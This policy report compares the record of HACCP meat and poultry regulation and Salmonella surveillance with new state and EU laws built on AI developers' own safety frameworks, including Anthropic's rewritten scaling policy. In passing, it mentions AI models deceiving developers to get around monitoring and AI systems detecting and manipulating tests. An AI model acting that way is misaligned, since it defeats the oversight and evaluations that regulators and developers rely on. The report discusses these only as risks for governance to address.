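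Tierney, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections*, examined how much this matters for Salmonella. They compared 2006–2014 with 2015–2023:

| Salmonella infections per 100,000 people | 2006–2014 | 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| Diagnosed by culture | 15.7 | 9.9 |
| Diagnosed by a rapid test | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Confirmed by culture, whichever test came first | 15.7 | 14.3 |

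The rapid tests mostly picked up milder cases that nobody would have diagnosed before, and these could hide a real fall in illness. The 37 percent drop in infections diagnosed by culture exaggerates the improvement, because doctors would have cultured many of the other patients if the rapid test had not existed. The 9 percent fall in culture-confirmed infections is a better but still rough guide, because that count includes some mild cases the old methods would have missed and excludes patients whose rapid test nobody followed up with a culture. The later period also includes the pandemic, when reported foodborne illness dropped for reasons that had little to do with meat.

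The increase in Listeria infections from 0.27 to 0.36 per 100,000 means only roughly 50 more cases a year in an area with about 54 million residents.

These comparisons will soon be harder to make. The methods paper *Enhanced Bayesian Spline Regression Approach for Modelling Trends in Infections* notes that in 2025 FoodNet made reporting optional for every disease except Salmonella and STEC infection. States can still report Campylobacter and Listeria cases, and other surveillance systems cover both, but the four-pathogen series is no longer complete. The last usable Campylobacter figure is from 2023, which leaves a gap for a common chicken pathogen while FSIS is proposing to let chicken plants run faster.

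### A fifth of the cases

Even a perfect count of salmonellosis would be a poor measure of meat inspection, because people also catch it from eggs, fruit, vegetables and animals. Two large outbreaks in the late 2000s came from raw produce and peanut butter. In 2023, fruit, vegetable row crops and chicken caused the most multistate outbreaks, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Fruit, Salmonella Caused Most Multistate Foodborne Illness Outbreaks in 2023, per CDC* (2025).

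Most patients are not part of any outbreak, and nobody finds out which food made them ill. The consumer group Consumer Reports attributes nearly one-fifth of American Salmonella infections to chicken and turkey. FSIS has conceded that the true share is unknown.

If poultry causes one-fifth of Salmonella infections, it accounted for about three of the 15.2 infections per 100,000 people in 2024. FSIS (2016) designed its standards for chicken parts and ground poultry to cut illness from those products by at least 30 percent. A 30 percent cut across all poultry would have lowered the national rate by about 0.9, roughly the difference between the older and newer counts for the same period. Even if companies had removed all Salmonella from chicken and turkey, the rate would have been about 12.2, above the government's 2030 target of 11.5.

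Likewise, if poultry had become 20 percent more dangerous, the national rate would have risen by only 0.6, too little to detect in the FoodNet figures. Consumer Reports says that Salmonella infections from poultry have increased steadily over the past decade, while FSIS's tests of chicken parts suggest the opposite. Both could be true, because FSIS's standards are based on how many samples contain any Salmonella, not on how much they contain or how dangerous the strain is.

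### HACCP, the *E. coli* ban and the carcass washes

CDC partly credited the HACCP rule for the drop in illness between 1996 and 2001. Besides the seafood and egg programs of those years, the Consumer Federation of America lists better farming practices, HACCP for juice and changes in how people buy food as other factors. Juice HACCP can't explain much of that drop, since FDA introduced the requirement only in 2001.

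The ban on *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef is arguably the clearest success. All four pathogens came under the same HACCP rule, but only this one was banned in raw meat, and it fell the most. In 2011 FSIS extended the ban to six more strains, which federal scientists think probably reduced illness too.

Campylobacter complicates that argument. Infections fell by 48 percent between 1997 and 2009, almost as much as *E. coli* O157:H7, even though FSIS neither banned it in raw meat nor had any standard for it until 2011. HACCP could explain the decline, since a plant that keeps feces off its birds also keeps off Campylobacter, but so could antimicrobial washes. Neither accounts for the rise in infections from Salmonella, which comes from the same birds. The produce and peanut butter outbreaks explain some of the difference, but comparing four pathogens with different sources can only suggest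 an answer.

The 1996 rule let each plant decide whether to use antimicrobial treatments, and many adopted washes to meet their control limits or pass their tests. The washes were how HACCP worked in those plants, so HACCP and the washes are not really rival explanations.

Meat and poultry plants also had reasons beyond the rule to invest in food safety, including demands from the restaurants and retailers that bought from them. The department's Economic Research Service found that between 1996 and 2000, plants made $570 million in long-term investments to comply with the rule and another $360 million that it did not require. If restaurants and retailers would have insisted on cleaner meat anyway, before-and-after comparisons give HACCP too much credit.

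The same service estimated that the rule raised plants' production costs by about 1.1 percent, or 0.4 cents a pound for poultry and 1.2 cents for beef. It put this cost at less than half of what the country saved on health care because of the rule. The cost estimate is reasonably reliable because it comes from what plants spent. The savings estimate depends on how many illnesses the rule prevented, which the illness data can't show, so the favorable ratio isn't independent evidence that HACCP worked.

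### Did food become less safe?

These figures give little support to the critics' claim that food became less safe after HACCP. Salmonella was less common on every kind of raw meat that FSIS tested in 2002 than before the rule, and three of the four main infections fell over the following decade. Meat might have been safer if FSIS had combined the new testing with its inspectors' old powers, but nobody tried that policy.

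The claim that HACCP made food safer is probably right about contamination in the first few years. The best evidence concerns Salmonella, and it supports the whole 1996 package, in which companies wrote plans and the government tested the results. It does not show that the plans would have worked without the tests, and the case of chicken parts suggests they might not have. Plants had HACCP plans for well over a decade, but hardly any tested parts until FSIS was about to set a standard.

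For illness, I would put much less weight on either claim. The early declines are real, but FoodNet has almost no baseline data from before HACCP, and the HACCP rule was only one of many changes. Salmonellosis has not clearly improved since the early 2000s.

### The framework FSIS withdrew

In August 2024, FSIS proposed to treat some Salmonella much as it treats *E. coli* O157:H7. The proposal would have made it illegal to sell raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, ground chicken or ground turkey contaminated with certain levels and types of Salmonella. According to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*, the threshold was 10 colony-forming units (roughly, live bacteria) per gram, and the rule targeted the most virulent types.

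This would have addressed the weakness of counting positive tests, since a bird with a trace of a mild strain poses much less risk than one covered in a dangerous strain. It would also have avoided the legal problem that stopped FSIS from closing the Texas beef grinder, because the product itself would have been illegal regardless of conditions in the plant.

The framework would also have required every poultry slaughter plant to sample birds both early on the line and after chilling, chart the results statistically and send them to FSIS electronically, according to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025). Paired samples show how much contamination the plant removes, so a company couldn't have blamed all of it on its suppliers. Mandatory reporting would have given the government the kind of data that ConAgra and Maple Leaf had kept to themselves before their outbreaks. FSIS had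 also considered a Salmonella limit for flocks arriving at the plant, but decided that the research did not support one. Many small producers had said a limit would overwhelm them.

FSIS received 7,089 comments, of which 1,415 were not part of organized letter campaigns. The most disputed issues included the agency's legal authority, the chosen levels and types, the science, and the cost to small growers and processors. FSIS withdrew the proposal on April 25, 2025, saying the comments raised important issues that needed more thought. It did not say which objections it found persuasive. FSIS (2025) said it would consider whether to update the existing standards instead.

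FSIS has also delayed a narrower rule that would ban the sale of breaded, stuffed raw chicken if the chicken has at least one colony-forming unit of Salmonella per gram. These products can look cooked, so the case for banning them is stronger than it is for ordinary raw chicken.

FSIS has since offered only voluntary measures. On June 26, 2026, it announced a pilot in which poultry plants can either measure Salmonella at several points in their process, known as *biomapping*, or add a validated critical control point for Salmonella to their HACCP plans. In return, they may ask to test carcasses less often, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). A control point for Salmonella is still optional, 28 years after large poultry plants had to start controlling their likely hazards.

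Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents food poisoning victims, complains in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* that the pilot "measures. It does not decide." He is right that it sets no new limit on what companies may sell. The measurements could still be valuable, because biomapping has to include the amount of Salmonella present, which the existing standards ignore. But the plants will be volunteers, as they were in HIMP, so FSIS will have the same trouble applying their results to other plants.

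Participating plants can also have FSIS assess them over as little as 13 weeks instead of 52. A plant that fixes a problem benefits sooner from a shorter window, but the result is less reliable. Suppose FSIS takes one sample a week and allows one positive in 13, close to the current proportion of five in 51. A plant with Salmonella on 20 percent of its birds, the average before HACCP, would pass 23 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent under the current limit.

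## What the record implies for writing AI developers' safety frameworks into law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that rest partly on *safety frameworks*, documents in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes the framework, much as a meat plant writes its HACCP plan, and the government can then hold the developer to it.

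*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) raised the possibility that governments would write developers' voluntary safety frameworks into regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing before Britain's AI Safety Summit, contrasted the summit's narrow focus with the broader way governments regulate medicine, transport and food. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Meat fits that finding only partly, because FSIS capped Salmonella but let each plant choose its own critical limits. The part-by-part comparison with HACCP below is this report's own inference from the meat and seafood record.

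### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models face the heaviest duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Those above that revenue threshold must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased models against theft (AGORA's online copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

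The ten subjects work like HACCP's seven principles. The company must address each one but chooses its own answers, so a framework with a very high threshold covers the subject as fully as one with a low threshold.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027 and copies much of California's wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates a developer-funded office inside the state's financial regulator to run the law. The office can write rules and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

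Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from transparency to verification. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

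*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, explains that a European code of practice spells out what the AI Act requires for the most capable models. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the company. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing.

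| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who approves it in advance | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but the Commission's AI Office receives it from companies that signed the code |
| Who sees the evidence | The public and the state see summaries | The public and the state see summaries | An auditor sees it unredacted; the state gets a redacted report | The Commission can demand it |
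| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on the harm |
| Largest fine for a breach | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Framework duties begin | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

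The state laws and the meat laws have opposite gaps in their penalties. FSIS can close a plant but not fine it, and it was often reluctant to close one. The three states can seek fines when a developer violates its framework, but their acts do not let them halt a model over it. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, although fines for several violations would add up. California's maximum was $10 million before legislators cut it, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. A summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex describes a version of SB 53 with annual independent audits, which the enacted text lacks.

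### How the parts line up

| Under HACCP | Under the AI laws | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Company's plan | Safety framework | The plan stays at the plant; the public can read the framework, apart from redactions |
| Critical limit | Capability threshold | A limit is a measurement; a threshold is a judgment about what a model could do |
| Noncompliance record | Incident report | An inspector writes the record; the developer writes the report |
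| Salmonella test | Outside evaluation | FSIS took samples and applied its own cap; the developer decides how to use evaluators |
| Resident inspector | Embedded evaluator | Federal law puts inspectors in meat plants; none of the three states requires evaluators to work inside a developer |

A capability threshold is only loosely comparable to a critical limit. If a carcass is at 54°F in a plant with a limit of 50°F, something has gone wrong. A model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards, but it may be working as its developer hoped. The threshold determines which controls apply, as the hazard analysis does in a meat plant. A developer that sets a threshold too high avoids the safeguards, just as a plant that left a hazard out of its analysis avoided having a control point for it.

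Incident reports cover much less than noncompliance records did. FSIS inspectors wrote up dirty equipment and missing log entries. Under all three state acts, the theft of a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

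California's legislators deliberately narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, according to the Assembly analysis, by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. The definition therefore leaves out most warnings. Maple Leaf's positive swabs, for example, had not hurt anyone when the laboratory returned the results, and Canadian law did not require the company to report them. Developers must send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are a partial substitute for reports of warnings, but the developers write them themselves.

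The state laws do not firmly require outside evaluation. A developer's report on a new model must state to what extent third-party evaluators took part, but a truthful statement that none did would seem to satisfy that requirement.

An embedded evaluator would be an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and records. The closest equivalent in the state laws is Illinois' auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays to check compliance with the act once a year. A company can also admit evaluators voluntarily, but it can usually send them away, whereas a plant that sent away its FSIS inspector would have to close.

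### Anthropic rewrites its own limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The early versions matched levels of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026, and changed much of this:

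| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | A company commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
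| Argument that the risk is acceptable at that threshold | A company commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |

Anthropic also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and regular Risk Reports on its models.

Anthropic's explanation was that one developer cannot keep the world safe alone, and that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which would be familiar to meat inspectors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

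Anthropic published the new text and defended it, unlike a plant that quietly trims its HACCP plan. It kept the protections already in place, and the old policy had always contained an escape clause in case competitors did less. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than promises a company won't keep. They still concluded that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

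By July 8 Anthropic had issued four more revisions, at least one of which tightened oversight. In April Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A company that can loosen its limits without permission can also tighten them, so the revisions alone are not evidence of bad faith. But outsiders are relying on a text that changed five times in under five months.

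The state laws would have allowed the February rewrite. They require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to agree with the justification. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so the question did not arise directly. It keeps the two documents separate partly because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently than the company does. Because they are separate, California's penalty for breaking a framework applies to the compliance document and probably not to the better-known policy, although the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still cover both. Plants did something similar under HACCP when they ran more controls than they declared.

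### The argument that HACCP is a warning

The first step of the argument, that a company's own document determines much of what the government can enforce, comes from reading the statutes. In all three states, a developer breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". In Illinois, an auditor checks whether the developer's framework covers the required subjects and whether the developer followed it, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are set correctly.

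A company therefore has reason to promise less. The meat record supports this well, since plants that had used HACCP voluntarily generally cut their control points when the rule became compulsory. Anthropic's account of its incentives under its old policy points the same way, even though that policy was voluntary. Developers also face an opposite pressure that meat plants, whose plans are private, never did. Anyone can read a developer's framework and compare it with a rival's, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* argued that public grades could set off a race to the top.

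The next premise is that officials cannot tell a sound framework from a weak one. GAO found in 2002 that FSIS had far too few people who could judge a HACCP plan, even though it had run meat inspection for decades. California sends its reports to an emergency services office, and New York's new office is part of a financial regulator. Neither agency started out with expertise in biological weapons or machine learning. They may hire people who have it, and New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of doing so, whereas FSIS had to ask Congress for money and was refused. The premise is therefore plausible for now but far from certain.

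Critics also point out that the company holds the evidence. Ayobami's self-published policy paper, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the absence of verification among the main weaknesses of frameworks that companies write and enforce themselves. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital fairness AI self regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework* adds that when a company controls its own definitions and benchmarks, outsiders cannot tell a real safety improvement from a relabeling. Illinois partly addresses this because its auditor can see the unredacted files, but the state itself gets only the redacted report, even on request.

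The last premise is that breaches will have few consequences, as they did at plants with dozens of repeat violations. Nobody can know this yet, because California's act has been in force for less than a year and the framework duties in the other two states haven't started. New York and Illinois set a higher maximum penalty for later violations, which is more than FSIS had, but no state's act specifies how many breaches would be too many.

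If every premise held, the law would give the public a document but little assurance about the practices behind it. That still would not show that the public was worse off than with no law.

### What defenders of the laws can answer

The strongest answer to the charge is that AI had no inspectorate to displace. HIMP moved government inspectors away from the carcass, whereas SB 53 displaced no inspectors and added published documents, incident reports and fines where there had been voluntary promises. In this respect AI resembles seafood, where HACCP arrived together with more frequent inspections and compliance improved. These laws therefore don't hand existing oversight to developers, but the new checks may still be thin, as FDA's became when it cut back its seafood inspections.

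Defenders also say that disclosure comes first and stronger duties follow. Supporters of SB 53 called it a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Governor Gavin Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states. The argument has held up so far, since Illinois added audits within ten months. Meat regulation is a less encouraging precedent, because FSIS took 15 years to tighten its Salmonella limit for chickens. Progress seems to depend on whether the first law requires a later review. California's law requires an annual review of its definitions, and the New York and Illinois offices must report each year with any changes they recommend to the act, but none of these provisions requires a legislature to act.

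A third argument is that detailed rules on method would soon be out of date. FSIS made this argument about plant technology in 1996, and it is much stronger for AI. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A statute that required today's tests would probably do harm within a year or two.

But a government that leaves methods to companies can still require results, as FSIS did with its *E. coli* ban and its *Salmonella* limits. Some duties hardly go out of date, such as keeping every test result, showing it to the regulator and admitting visitors. Anthropic itself thinks the best long-run arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. American consumer groups wanted similar prior approval for HACCP plans,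 but FSIS refused.

### Where meat is a poor guide

A thermometer gives nearly the same reading whoever holds it, but no comparable test exists for whether a model would significantly help someone build a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems caused by a lack of scientific consensus from those where everyone agrees on what to do and companies fall short. An auditor can catch a company that ignores agreed practice but can't settle where a threshold belongs when the experts disagree, and may then approve the paperwork instead.

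Unlike meat, an AI system may also behave differently when it is tested. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and that they may eventually do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments. A company's log could then be wrong even if every employee were honest.

The size and rarity of the harm matter even more. The state laws address single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the failures of most human projects have known bounds, but those of frontier AI often don't. HACCP was built for ordinary failures. A plant's hazard analysis mostly covers what has happened before, so an unprecedented catastrophe would be easy to leave out.

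Rare harms also make it hard to learn whether a law is working. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance that none of them does so in five years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If the yearly risk were ten times smaller, the chance would be 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. Five years without a catastrophe is the more likely outcome in both cases, so it would give regulators little evidence about which level of risk they faced.

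The part of the 1996 package that worked best was the government's own count of contaminated samples. A regulator of AI can have outsiders test for dangerous capabilities, which is worth doing, but it cannot count catastrophes and set a cap. If results are that hard to check, there is a stronger case for watching the process closely.

Overseeing AI developers would take fewer people than overseeing meat plants because there are so few developers. FSIS needs thousands of inspectors to cover its plants. If a government placed ten evaluators with each of the dozen companies that Williams and Freund count, it would need 120 people. Each would cost far more than a meat inspector, and the companies would compete to hire them, but the total cost would be small compared with the companies' revenue.

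Embedding evaluators in AI companies would not be enough. At XL Foods, government staff worked in the plant and came to share its relaxed habits, so evaluators would need to rotate, and other officials would need to make unpredictable visits. Inspectors under HACCP also had to wait while the company's system ran its course. An embedded evaluator with no right to report problems to the state would be in a similar position, and perhaps a worse one, because the company could cite the evaluator's presence as proof of oversight.

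### What a statute could fix in advance

The most useful power a legislature can keep is deciding which hazards a framework must cover. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer lists radiological and nuclear risks or cyber operations, which Williams and Freund suggest may reflect a view that these are unlikely to be catastrophic. The state laws define catastrophic risk to include expert help with radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A developer must therefore address those hazards in the framework it gives the state, even if its own policy omits them. FSIS never gave plants a binding list of hazards, and plants left hazards out.

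Requiring developers to hand over test results would do more than shortening the deadline for reporting incidents, because neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline applies to a warning that isn't reportable. ConAgra and Maple Leaf both had test results showing trouble before people fell ill. For AI, the equivalent would be every evaluation of a dangerous capability, including runs the developer considered flawed or inconclusive. These results could help an attacker, but the states could exempt them from public-records laws, as they already do with incident reports.

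Illinois could also take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The rules against financial interests and result-based fees are sensible, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The state could assign auditors from an approved list and have developers pay into a common fund. There may be few auditors to assign at first. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has argued that no well-established organizations exist to review its reports more broadly. They reply that companies could help create such organizations by committing to use them. FSIS had a similar shortage of specialists, but Illinois has until 2028, and the law should create some of the demand for auditors.

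Whistleblower protection is one area where the AI laws already improve on the 1996 rule, which had none. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. California also puts a heavy burden of proof on the employer once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal. These provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger would have to rely on general whistleblower law.
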